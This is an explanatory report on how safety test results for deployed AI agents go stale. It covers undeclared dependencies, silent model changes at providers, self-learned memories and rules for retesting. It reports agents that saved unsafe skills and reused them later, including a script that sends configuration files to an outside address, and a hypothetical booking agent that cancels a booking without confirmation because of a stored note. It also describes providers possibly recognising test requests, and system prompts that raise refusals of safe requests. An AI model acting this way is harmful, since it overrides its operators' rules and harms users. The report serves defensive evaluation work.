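Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed the histories of 714 public pipelines to find out how often declarations are incomplete. The pipelines use Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool for machine-learning projects. A DVC pipeline consists of stages, such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it. A file lists each stage's command, inputs, settings and outputs. When someone runs the pipeline again, DVC repeats a stage only if its definition, a listed input or a listed setting has changed, and otherwise reuses the stored output. A stage is therefore like a safety test with declared dependencies, and its stored output is like a test result.

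The researchers started with 3,524 candidate repositories. They kept those with at least two stages, at least one Python stage that their software could analyse, and at least ten usable commits (saved sets of changes). After removing copies, they had 714 repositories with 38,083 commits. The median repository had 4 stages and 23 commits.

For each commit, the replay program worked out which stages DVC would rerun and checked the result against a reference list of the code and configuration each stage depends on. To build the list, the program started from the script a stage runs, followed every import of local code, and added configuration files that the code mentions by name. It ignored edits to comments and formatting. If something on the list had changed but DVC would have reused the stage, the program recorded a stale reuse.

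DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs. In 3.3% of commits, it reused at least one stage whose code or configuration had changed (95% interval 2.4% to 4.5%). This happened at least once in 218 pipelines, or 31%. Counting changes to the software environment, such as a new library version, would raise the share of commits to 13.2%. The researchers report that figure separately because they can't tell from their analysis which of these changes matter to which stages.

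Gaps in the declarations were common. In the latest versions of the pipelines, 54% of the 3,969 stages that run Python code depended on at least one local code file that they did not declare, and 6% did not even declare the script they run. Most gaps usually cause no trouble because the undeclared file rarely changes unless a declared file changes too.

Evaluation stages, whose outputs are the closest equivalent to a safety scorecard, had the highest rate of stale reuse. Of the evaluation stages that DVC would have reused, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.8% of training stages and 2.0% of data-preparation stages. Evaluation accounted for 15% of all stage runs in the replay but 29% of the stale reuses. When the researchers ran their full gate on these histories, it released all 1,237 commits in which the replay had found stale reuse, because every signature and declared digest was correct.

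### How many of the gaps mattered

An undeclared change may be harmless. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla therefore picked 40 of the stale commits at random and examined them by hand. They confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36 and attributed the other four to errors in their analysis program. In 22 of the 36, the change did not affect what the stage does. For example, someone had added a constant that the code never used.

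In the remaining 14, the change plausibly altered the stage's output. One of these pipelines ran a benchmark of language-model agents. Someone had rewritten the system prompt and changed the text-generation settings, but DVC would have kept the results from the old version. Of the replay cases the researchers describe, this is the most similar to the hotel's shortened prompt.

If the audit is representative, about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that the change had plausibly altered. Because the sample was small, the true share could range from about 0.7% to 1.7%.

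The researchers also tried to measure the effect directly by running stages before and after the change. They sampled 40 of the 124 suitable cases, and only three produced a usable comparison. One output changed and two stayed the same. The changed output came from a pipeline that predicts which customers will leave. Someone had added 13 items to a list of customer characteristics in an undeclared settings file, so the pipeline produced a different training table.

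Four of the other cases gave different outputs in two runs of the old version, and one ran before the change but crashed after it. The remaining 32 failed for reasons such as missing files, missing packages and errors in the code. The three usable cases confirm that stale reuse can preserve an outdated result, but they are far too few to show how often this happens.

The replay may undercount stale reuse because its reference list misses code that a program loads dynamically, files whose paths the program computes, and data outside the repository. It may also overcount because it includes changes to imported files even if the stage never uses the part that changed. Many public DVC repositories are course or personal projects, and most commits are not releases. Companies that deploy agents may declare their dependencies more or less carefully, so the 3.3% figure is not an estimate of their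 rate.

### The Cook County valuation pipeline

One of the affected pipelines belongs to the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which publishes the code behind its initial valuations of residential properties. Until August 2024, the pipeline's DVC file listed the data and settings for each stage, but not the scripts that the stages run.

The evaluation script calculates statistics that indicate whether property assessments are uniform and whether they favour cheaper or more expensive homes. Until someone corrected one line on 24 January 2024, the script capped estimated property values at 1 before this calculation, so an estimate of 300,000 would have become 1. The corrected line made 1 the minimum instead.

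The documented way to run the project's pipeline is a DVC command that reruns only the stages DVC detects as out of date. Because the evaluation script was not a declared dependency, that command would have kept the statistics from before the correction. A gate that compared declared dependencies would have accepted those old statistics.

In the replay, stale reuse occurred in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, and the evaluation stage accounted for 50 of the stale reuses. The maintainers then added each stage's script to its dependencies, and no stale reuse occurred in the next 141 commits. This supports Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's method, because the maintainers made the correction that the analysis would have recommended. The replay does not show whether the office ever relied on outdated statistics.

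### Listing dependencies automatically

Developers can close most of these gaps by having software list the imported code. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla added every imported local file to each stage's dependencies, stale reuse fell from 3.3% to 0.4% of commits, and the pipelines still skipped 81.6% of stage runs. Repeating every stage whenever an undeclared code, configuration or environment file changed also cut stale reuse to 0.4%, but the pipelines then skipped only 45.3% of runs.

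Library versions needed a separate rule, which was to repeat every Python stage after a change to an environment file. With this rule added, the pipelines avoided 73.8% of runs, and stale reuse was 0.4% even when the researchers counted environment changes.

*Eureka* (2026), which describes a system of agents for scientific discovery, formally proves that one missing dependency can leave a conclusion in force after its basis is gone.

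The booking agent's scaffold could have the same kind of gap. Suppose its main script imports a helper file that shortens long conversations before the model reads them. If the definition hash covers only the main script, a developer could edit the helper so that it drops the guest's remark "I'm only thinking about it", and ROOT-1 would still match. Software that follows imports would add the helper to the list, but it would not find a prompt that the live agent fetches from a web console, so someone still has to declare such inputs.

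### Repeating a sample of stored tests

An organisation can also look for gaps in its list of declared dependencies by repeating some tests even when everything on the list matches. This is called shadow re-execution. If the new result differs from the stored one by more than chance would explain, something not on the list has probably changed.

Suppose the organisation repeats a random fraction *r* of the reused tests at each release. A fault then escapes detection through *n* releases with probability

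(1 − *r*)^*n*.

If 10% of the tests are repeated at each release (*r* = 10%), about one fault in eight would remain hidden after 20 releases (*n* = 20), since 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12. Repeating 20% of the tests would reduce that to about 1%.

The formula assumes that a repeated test always exposes the fault. If it exposes it only with probability *q*, the fault goes undetected through *n* releases with probability (1 − *rq*)^*n*. In the audit, 35% of the stale reuses plausibly altered an output. With *q* = 0.35, the probability that the fault is still undetected after 20 releases rises from 12% to 49%.

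Safety tests of agents are especially likely to miss a fault because their results vary by chance. If an undeclared change made the hotel's agent cancel wrongly in 1% of conversations, there would still be about a 13% chance (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13) that 200 new trials would contain no errors, the same result the chain saw before.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated shadow re-execution on the pipeline histories, repeating 10% of reused stages. They first assumed that developers would add each missing dependency when a shadow run exposed it. Under that assumption, the shadow runs reduced commits with stale reuse by only 22%, or by 12% if they could detect only the share of changes that plausibly altered an output. Repairs lagged because new files kept introducing undeclared dependencies.

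Treating the first discrepancy as a sign that the whole list was unreliable worked better. Switching a repository to automatic import lists at that point reduced stale reuse by 55%, or 41% under the more cautious assumption. Using automatic lists from the start reduced it by 87%. Even under the more favourable assumption, shadow runs exposed a gap in only 46% of the affected repositories, so a history without discrepancies is weak evidence that the declarations are complete.

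### Hosted models behind a fixed name

Import analysis cannot inspect a model that runs on a provider's servers. The hotel chain can only record the model's name and rely on the provider to keep serving the same model under that name.

Requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias such as "latest" reduces the risk that the model will change. According to TAIRC, OpenAI offers dated snapshots, and Anthropic distinguishes pinned identifiers from older aliases that point to dated releases. If the hotel tested an alias and recorded only the alias, it may be impossible to tell later which model produced the result.

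A snapshot name does not guarantee identical answers. TAIRC notes that OpenAI tries to make output reproducible but does not guarantee it, and that Anthropic warns that identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero, the least random setting. One reason is that providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculations. Running the model on different processors can also alter them slightly.

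Faults at the provider can cause larger changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Companies that host models with publicly available weights (the numbers a model learns in training) may run a compressed version to save money. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the Llama endpoints (the addresses where customers send requests to a particular model) differed from the published weights.

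### Detecting a changed model

A deployer can test for such changes by sending requests and analysing the replies. Comparing two answers is not enough, because the output also depends on the requested configuration and the provider's serving software (*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, 2026).

If the weights are public, the deployer can run a trusted copy for comparison. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use such a copy to detect compressed, harmfully fine-tuned or entirely different models. Their queries have no obvious pattern, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model. This method does not work for closed models, because outsiders have no copy to run.

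**Log probabilities.** Before a language model chooses a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" many times and ask for one token in reply. They average the log probability of each token over two periods and compute

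*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *m* is the number of different tokens and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i*. To judge whether *S* is larger than chance would explain, they repeatedly shuffle the replies between the two periods and recalculate it.

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, versus $146 for a method that compares longer text samples. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, returned log probabilities.

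The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them involved models with public weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record of what had happened, so they counted only differences far outside an endpoint's usual variation. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. One of the two that replied, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

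The endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes each per year. At that rate, an endpoint would have about a 19% chance of changing at least once within 90 days, the maximum age of the hotel's test results. The rate varied greatly between providers, so the hotel's risk could be much lower or higher.

In their 2026 work, Chauvin and colleagues detect model changes from output text alone, without log probabilities. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. At the lowest temperature, an unchanged model will sometimes answer with one and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the model always gives the same answer.

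The researchers find these prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. They then collect 50 replies to each chosen prompt as a reference and later compare them with three new replies. If two answers are equally likely, three new replies will all be the same 25% of the time even when nothing has changed, which is too often for a reliable alarm. The researchers therefore combine the results from several prompts. With five such prompts, the chance of this happening on every one is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%.

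Daily checks of 53 inexpensive endpoints over 23 days revealed lasting changes on eight. The provider Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog. Requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 now went to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A deployer that checked only its own configuration would have seen the old name and a matching hash.

Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method does not work on every endpoint. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found suitable prompts on only 78%. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token it produced.

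Prompts chosen for one model may stop working after that model changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint, before and after a change. Its statistical method accumulates evidence over time, so an observer does not have to fix the number of checks in advance.

An alarm from any of these methods does not show what the provider changed or whether the agent has become less safe. The most sensitive methods can react to a new processor as well as to new weights. An alarm is still a good reason to repeat the hotel's cancellation trials, which measure the behaviour the approval depends on. The absence of an alarm is less informative, particularly if the provider could recognise the test requests and treat them differently.

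### Scores that changed between releases

Monitoring the model covers only part of a deployed agent. In the working paper *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied a complete agent, Zara, which the recruitment firm micro1 uses to conduct job interviews by voice and video. During the five-month study, from March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches on matters such as response delays, interruptions and conversation structure. The tests concerned reliability more than safety.

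The researchers first had to separate changes in the agent from differences between reviewers. One reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another. When the stricter reviewer joined in May, the raw average stopped rising even though the agent was improving. The average adjusted for reviewer strictness rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

The firm's code records showed three releases that affected the agent's behaviour, but its scores also changed between releases, so the releases alone do not explain the changes in its performance. The typical weekly movement was 0.075 standard deviations over the whole period and 0.086 when the researchers excluded the intervals that contained a release. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, occurred between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the previous release.

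Zhang and Esposito give three possible explanations, which their data cannot separate:

- Someone may have changed settings, infrastructure or prompts that the firm kept outside the code repository.
- The model's provider may have updated the model behind its fixed version name.
- The interviews themselves may have changed. The share for software and engineering jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May, and from June fewer candidates came through referrals.

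Of these, a complete definition hash would have revealed only a change on the firm's own side, such as an edited prompt or setting.

The researchers also estimated how quickly an evaluation loses its value if the firm releases nothing new. Let *P* be the variance of the estimated score just after an evaluation, and *q* the variance that unexplained movement adds each week. After *h* weeks, the standard deviation of the forecast is

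√(*P* + *qh*).

This comes to 0.18 after four weeks, 0.20 after about five, and 0.25 after eight. The largest change around a release is also 0.20, so after about five weeks the firm could not tell whether a change of that size had taken place.

Five weeks is a very rough estimate because it rests on only 14 batches, and the 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks. Much of the unexplained movement also came from the single jump in late May. Once the researchers allowed for that jump, the remaining scores were consistent with no movement. The study covers one agent at one firm, so the figure should not serve as a general expiry date. The finding that performance changed between recorded releases is better supported than any estimate of how fast it changed.

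### Memory and self-written skills

Some agents change themselves as they work. An agent with memory saves facts, preferences or lessons for later conversations. It may also write skills, which are procedures it can follow for similar tasks. The deployer decides whether the agent can save this material but doesn't write it, so it is not part of the agent definition. The definition hash can therefore stay the same while the agent learns to behave differently.

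Suppose the hotel chain restores the confirmation line, adds a memory to its booking agent, repeats the trials and approves the new version. A regular guest then asks the agent to stop requesting confirmation every time, and the agent saves the note "Guests dislike confirmation requests". Weeks later, another guest wonders aloud about cancelling. The agent follows the note and cancels the booking, even though the prompt still requires confirmation and every digest matches.

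*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes this kind of wider use as a central risk. Information can be harmless in the conversation where it arises but become unsafe when the agent treats it as a general instruction or applies it to other people. The survey recommends separating permission to store information from permission to act on it. The hotel's agent could then remember the guest's request without gaining the authority to skip confirmation for everyone else.

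The survey also cites research in which experience from harmless tasks made web-based and embodied agents less safe, so blocking malicious users is not enough to keep an agent safe. Chen and colleagues argue for repeating tests over a longer period and checking whether a harmful memory returns after someone has removed it. Few of the studies they reviewed tested agents that had resumed learning after such a repair.

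Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested whether agents carry harmful skills into later work. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends local configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard procedure. In a later session, a user asks only for the standard scripts. The agent retrieves the saved skill and again sends out the files, although it would have handled the request safely without the skill.

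The researchers tested 21 combinations of four agents and several methods of saving skills. Each agent worked through sequences of 21 tasks. The first 18 alternated between groups of three malicious tasks and groups of three harmless ones. The researchers then cleared everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three more harmless tasks.

All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Without saved skills, the agents caused almost no harm on the same final tasks. A test before deployment, when an agent has not yet saved anything, could therefore give a good result that no longer holds after a few days of use.

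When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones as a control, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from exposure to malicious requests. In another experiment with two of the combinations, the first three malicious tasks raised the rate by 19 percentage points, and the next six added only 6 more points.

These rates do not predict how often a deployed agent would cause harm. Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, far more than most organisations would expect. All four agents used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Other models judged most of the results, although an independent judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers on about 94% of the task records they checked.

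Adding the saved material to the definition hash would make the changes visible. But if the booking agent saved a note after each of 2,000 daily conversations, its hash would change 2,000 times a day, and the hotel could not run 200 trials for every version. The hotel could instead freeze the memory between releases and test each batch of new notes before the agent uses them. The agent would learn more slowly, but the approved version would include everything it had learned so far.

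Mao and colleagues propose checking skills while the agent continues to learn. Their system, SafeEvolve, examines each new skill and tries to remove unsafe steps before saving it. It also considers a skill's risk when the agent looks for one to use, and withdraws skills that have led to harm. On one of the four agents, with two methods of saving skills, SafeEvolve reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks. But the agent also completed only 40.7% of these harmless tasks, down from 53.3%. With a second version, which tries to preserve the useful parts of a skill, the agent completed 52.0% of the tasks and caused harm in 5.3%. Under the stricter version, 18.8% of the skills that the agent saved were still unsafe.

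## Which changes make which test results void

When a gate detects that part of an agent has changed, someone has to decide which stored results still count. Suppose that, besides running its 200 cancellation trials, the invented hotel chain has tested whether the booking agent quotes room prices correctly and whether it hands a guest over to staff after two failed connections. If someone then shortens the prompt, the chain could repeat all three tests or only the cancellation trials. Repeating all three is safer but costs more.

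### The strict rule

Under the strictest policy, any change to the agent definition voids every result. The argument for it has three premises:

- A test result holds only for the agent that took the test.
- Any edit may change the agent's behaviour.
- Nobody can tell from the size of an edit how large its effect will be.

If all three are true, an organisation can't know which results have survived an edit, so it should rely on none of them.

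Some researchers come close to this position. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends testing an agent after any change to its prompt, knowledge base, tools or model. Many prompts consist of separately written modules. In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose retesting all existing modules whenever developers add a new one.

Every organisation extends test results beyond what it tested. The hotel chain uses 200 conversations to predict thousands of others. It can likewise extend a result from the agent it tested to an edited version if the edit cannot affect what the test measures. A longer wait between retries, for example, cannot affect trials in which every connection works.

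### Evidence on small prompt edits

There is good evidence that ordinary prompt edits can change behaviour, although the effects vary widely. *CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the same multiple-choice questions under several routine system prompts, which might ask for a concise answer, a cautious one, or only the letter of the chosen option. It then measured how much each model's score varied across the prompts.

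Across models, the standard deviation of the overall score ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest, and on one of the three benchmarks its standard deviation was 11.07 points, so a modest overall figure can hide a large effect on one kind of task. Some of this variation is probably chance, because each model answered each question only once per prompt. The study did not test agents or safety.

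Agents with open-ended instructions may be more sensitive to rewording. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports a small pilot in which researchers reworded an agent's prompt without changing its meaning. In one scenario, an agent based on a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in six of ten runs with the original prompt, none of ten with one rewording and all ten with another. This was one of the most striking results among many comparisons, but a split of 0 out of 10 against 10 out of 10 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

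Lin and Liu compared prompt edits of different lengths. Their test agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, rates from 1 to 5 how well a candidate's CV matches a job. They ran four versions of its prompt three times on each of 12 job descriptions, for a total of 144 trials.

| Edit | Change in average rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One irrelevant category added to the shared rules | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
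| An unrelated module of 200 lines added | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| Headings, symbols and section order changed | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

Only the shortest addition had a detectable effect, which supports the premise that an edit's size is a poor guide to its effect. The evidence is weak, though, because the interval for the added category barely excludes zero and the intervals for the other two edits are too wide to rule out a moderate effect. No edit changed the agent's final recommendation on any job.

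Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a short instruction that the company added to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, in April 2026. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

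Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations after every change to Claude Code's system prompt, so its policy for this one component is close to the strict rule.

### What a prompt edit tends to change

A prompt edit can also make a safety result look better without making the agent better at recognising danger. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with system prompts that set different priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests or answering directly. These prompts differed in purpose, so the study does not measure the effect of small edits.

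Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses. The researchers calculated

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher *d*′ means that the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower *c* means that it is more willing to refuse requests of either kind.

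The prompts affected *c* much more than *d*′. On average, *c* was 0.553 with prompts that prioritised answering and 0.302 with prompts that prioritised refusal, and it was lower with the refusal prompts for all 13 models. If *d*′ stays at 2.4, close to the averages in the study, this change in *c* raises the refusal rate from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4.0% to 6.7% for safe requests.

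A team that reran only its tests on unsafe requests would see a safer agent but miss that it also refused more harmless requests. An edit that affects refusals should therefore void the test results for both unsafe and harmless requests. The evidence is strongest for the ten open models, which the researchers tested on 850 requests. They tested the three leading commercial models on only 28 to 30.

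### Objections to voiding everything

Even an unchanged agent rarely repeats the same sequence of actions when it is run again, according to *Chronicle* (2026). Snowflake's *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations*, a guide that promotes the company's own testing software, uses a fictional lender and synthetic data. Average scores moved by at most 0.03 between identical runs, but the agent called different tools on 11 of the 40 questions.

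A different sequence of actions after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit had any effect. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which two versions reach different outcomes:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* reaches on request *x*, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A value above zero only identifies requests that someone should inspect. To interpret it, a team also needs the value for two runs of the same version. If outcomes in the lending example had varied as much as tool calls, that baseline would have been 11/40, or about 28%.

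However, an average can hide a real decline on some types of question. Snowflake also compared the lending agent with a version that had more detailed instructions. The new instructions fixed four failures but made the agent worse at retrieving information for two groups of questions. Average answer correctness changed by only 0.024, less than the largest difference between identical runs. Tests are still worth running despite random variation, but they need to be repeated enough times, and the results need to be examined by type of question.

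Repeating the old tests may also miss the problem. Anthropic tested its word limits before release, but the first set of evaluations did not reveal the decline. Another fault in Claude Code appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A change was supposed to clear the agent's earlier reasoning only once, but it did so on every turn. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. A team following the strict rule might therefore repeat every test it has and still release a faulty agent, so some changes require new tests.

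For inexpensive automated tests, repeating everything after each prompt edit is a sensible default. A full run of the lending evaluation costs about $12, and the hotel's 200 trials take 100 minutes. Repeating everything is much harder to justify if the tests need weeks of work by outside specialists, or if long queues tempt developers to make changes without telling anyone.

The strict argument's premises also don't establish that every result is in doubt. An edit might affect some results, and its size doesn't show which ones, but evaluators can often tell which tests it could affect from what the edited component does.

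### Voiding results by declared dependency

A narrower policy is to void only the results whose records list the changed component as a dependency, as Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate does. Under this policy, a longer wait between retries would void the hotel's handover test but not the cancellation trials, provided the trials' record doesn't list retry settings. Keeping the trials valid requires splitting the scaffold code into smaller components, because the cancellation test currently depends on all of it.

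This policy saves little work after prompt edits, because almost every test depends on the prompt. Even if the chain divided the prompt into modules and declared which module each test depends on, an edit to one module could still affect behaviour that another is supposed to control, because the model reads them together as one text. Testing every combination is impractical. Lin and Liu calculate that the 10,000 or so skills written for the agent platform OpenClaw form about 50 million pairs, and suggest testing a sample.

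Another compromise is to rerun a small fixed set of important tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a set that covers core tasks and past failures. It would run automatically after a change to the model, the prompt template or the way the system ranks retrieved documents, and after a major update to the documents themselves. The new answers can be worded differently from the old ones, as long as they do not add factual errors, weaken refusals or break other requirements. The hotel's cancellation trials would belong in such a set.

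*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes software that predicts which test results are most likely to get worse in a new version of an agent. The software groups similar tests, runs a few from each group on the new version and looks for changes in how the agent works. It then ranks the groups by how likely their results are to have deteriorated. The ranking was better than a random order for agents that repair software, the only kind the researchers tested. It can help a team decide what to test first, but a low rank does not show that an old result is still valid.

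### R-BED's table

Srivastava's proposed method, R-BED, accounts for both the size of a change and how much a result depends on the changed component. Each test record lists each component as critical, relevant or peripheral to the result. The table shows what happens after a change.

| Importance of the component | Patch (very small change) | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
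| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the result still holds. "Retest" means the organisation can't use the result for new decisions until it repeats the test, but the result can support the existing approval until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the result can no longer support any decision or approval.

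Six rules accompany the table:

1. Only declared dependencies count. If a record declares none, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.
2. A claim returns to "unresolved" when its evidence becomes invalid. While a retest is pending, the claim cannot justify giving the agent more authority.
3. If an approval relies on a result that is now invalid or needs a retest, the people responsible must review the approval.
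4. An approval cannot outlast the final expiry date of its evidence.
5. Any claim about a serious or irreversible harm needs at least one current evidence record.
6. The table does not account for many patches adding up, so each organisation should set its own limit.

The scheme is an untested proposal, and Srivastava describes the entries in the table as illustrative defaults. The only software for it is a demonstration script, and nobody knows how much work the records would require in a large organisation.

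The prompt is critical for the hotel's cancellation trials because its confirmation line is the only safeguard. The outcome therefore depends on how someone classifies removing that line.

- **As a patch**, it requires a review. A reviewer who compares the two prompts should notice the missing rule, but one who reads only the description "shorter prompt for faster replies" might not.
- **As a minor change**, it requires a retest. If the old result continued to support the approval for another week, the shortened prompt could handle 14,000 conversations before the deadline, at 2,000 a day.
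- **As a major change**, it makes the result invalid immediately.

Only the last classification gives adequate protection. The edit is short enough to count as a patch, but it removes the rule that the trials check. The hotel chain should therefore classify prompt edits by what they do, and treat any change to an instruction that a test checks as major. The handover test would then need only a review, because code performs the retries and the handover, so the prompt is peripheral to that test.

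In Srivastava's own example, a patch to the prompt of an invented refund agent leaves all the test results valid. This is more reasonable than it would be at the hotel, because a separate server blocks refunds above the limit whatever the model requests.

Nobody has found a reliable way to automate the classification. Fetch Rewards' *Eval Gate Operations* makes a similar distinction for edits to the instructions for the company's grading models. A change of wording gets an ordinary review. If a rewrite shifts the scores, its author must confirm that the pass thresholds have been recalculated or scheduled for recalculation. The company decided against software that classifies edits by comparing the old and new text, because it expected such software to flag harmless rewording or miss small edits that greatly change the meaning.

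### When the dependencies are unknown

Under R-BED's first rule, a patch has no effect on a result with no declared dependencies. Koch's more cautious scheme labels evidence after a change as unchanged, requiring revalidation, stale or unknown. An organisation can reuse a result only if the result's dependencies are unchanged and fully listed. If the list is incomplete, the organisation cannot assume that nothing has changed, and riskier work requires a wider set of new tests.

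Koch's approach is safer for the hotel's original scorecard, which had no list of dependencies. Under R-BED, the old result would have remained in force if the shortened prompt had been classified as a patch, whereas Koch's label would have been "unknown". Taken literally, however, his condition would stop a deployer from ever reusing results for a hosted model, because the deployer can't verify what runs on the provider's servers. An organisation that uses hosted models needs a written exception, supported by regular checks of the model's behaviour. Koch has not tested the scheme in practice.

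### Expiry by date or by content

A result can expire after a fixed time, when something changes, or both. ab-sdk's *Certification & Run Evidence* describes a software project that uses content alone to decide whether a result has expired. The project tests whether calls to an online service work and saves a sample response with each result. A result becomes stale when the digest of its sample response no longer matches. Older results without a digest also count as stale, because nobody can show that they are current.

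The developers rejected expiring results by date because the project's status report would then change even when the code had not. They also argue that it is more important to know whether a result belongs to the current material, which a digest shows.

They are right about the hotel's prompt edit. The chain's results expire after 90 days, and the edit came a week after the approval. A rule based only on dates would have kept the old result valid for almost 12 more weeks, covering about 166,000 conversations. Comparing digests would have revealed the mismatch immediately.

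Checking the content digest alone is not enough for an agent, though, because the digest stays the same if a provider silently changes a hosted model or guests start to make different requests. An expiry date limits how long such a change can go unnoticed, although choosing the date is largely a matter of judgement.

It is best to give test results an expiry date and also review them when the system changes. Under R-BED, someone reviews a result when its validity period ends or a declared dependency changes, whichever comes first. Srivastava suggests that approvals should last at most 90 days for systems that could cause serious harm and have weak controls or outdated evidence, and up to a year for less risky ones. He presents these periods as examples, and no data support them.

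### How many trials a retest needs

Running a shorter version of the original test after a small edit can make a dangerous agent look safe. Suppose the shortened prompt has raised the hotel agent's true failure rate to 2%. A retest of 50 conversations would show no failures 36% of the time, since 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36. With 200 conversations, that chance falls to 1.8%. The table shows the chance of a clean result for other failure rates.

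| True failure rate | 50 trials | 100 trials | 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 0.6% | Less than 0.01% |

A short retest can reveal a large deterioration, but it cannot show that the agent still meets the hotel chain's limit. The upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate must be no more than 2%. With no failures, it is 7.1% after 50 trials and 3.6% after 100. The chain needs at least 183 trials without a failure to meet the limit, so it can save very little by shortening the test.

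The required number also depends on the type of interval. Srivastava calculates that 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials are enough to show failure rates below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. These figures use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The hotel would need 149 trials with this bound instead of 183. Either method is defensible, but the chain should choose one before it sees the results.

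Adding 50 new trials to the 200 old ones and reporting 250 clean trials assumes that the old results still apply. The old trials used a different prompt, and the retest is meant to test that assumption.

Repeating a short test until it passes is no better, because a version with a true failure rate of 2% has a 74% chance of getting through at least one of three 50-trial tests without a failure. The chain should count every trial of the new version, including those from failed attempts.

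A safer way to save time is to stop at the first failure, since one failure in 200 trials exceeds the hotel's limit. If the new prompt caused unconfirmed cancellations in 5% of conversations, the first would occur after 20 trials on average. A good version would still have to complete the full test.

### Many small edits

Rules that excuse small edits have a further weakness. Suppose the first version below is the one the hotel chain tested, and developers then edit it three times:

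1. Always ask the guest to confirm before cancelling.
2. Ask the guest to confirm before cancelling.
3. Ask the guest to confirm before cancelling if the request is unclear.
4. Ask the guest to confirm if necessary.

The last version lets the model decide whether to ask at all, but a reviewer might approve every step towards it because each version looks like a small revision of the one before. A developer could also deliberately split a major change into patches to avoid a retest.

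Small risks add up even if the edits are unrelated. If each edit has a 3% chance of making the agent cancel wrongly more often, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 edits does so is

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%.

This calculation leaves out problems that arise only when edits combine. Twenty edits form 190 pairs, and a reviewer who considers each edit alone examines none of them. Anthropic found that its word limits reduced coding quality when combined with other prompt changes. Anthropic also took longer to trace users' complaints because three separate changes to Claude Code had affected different groups of users at different times.

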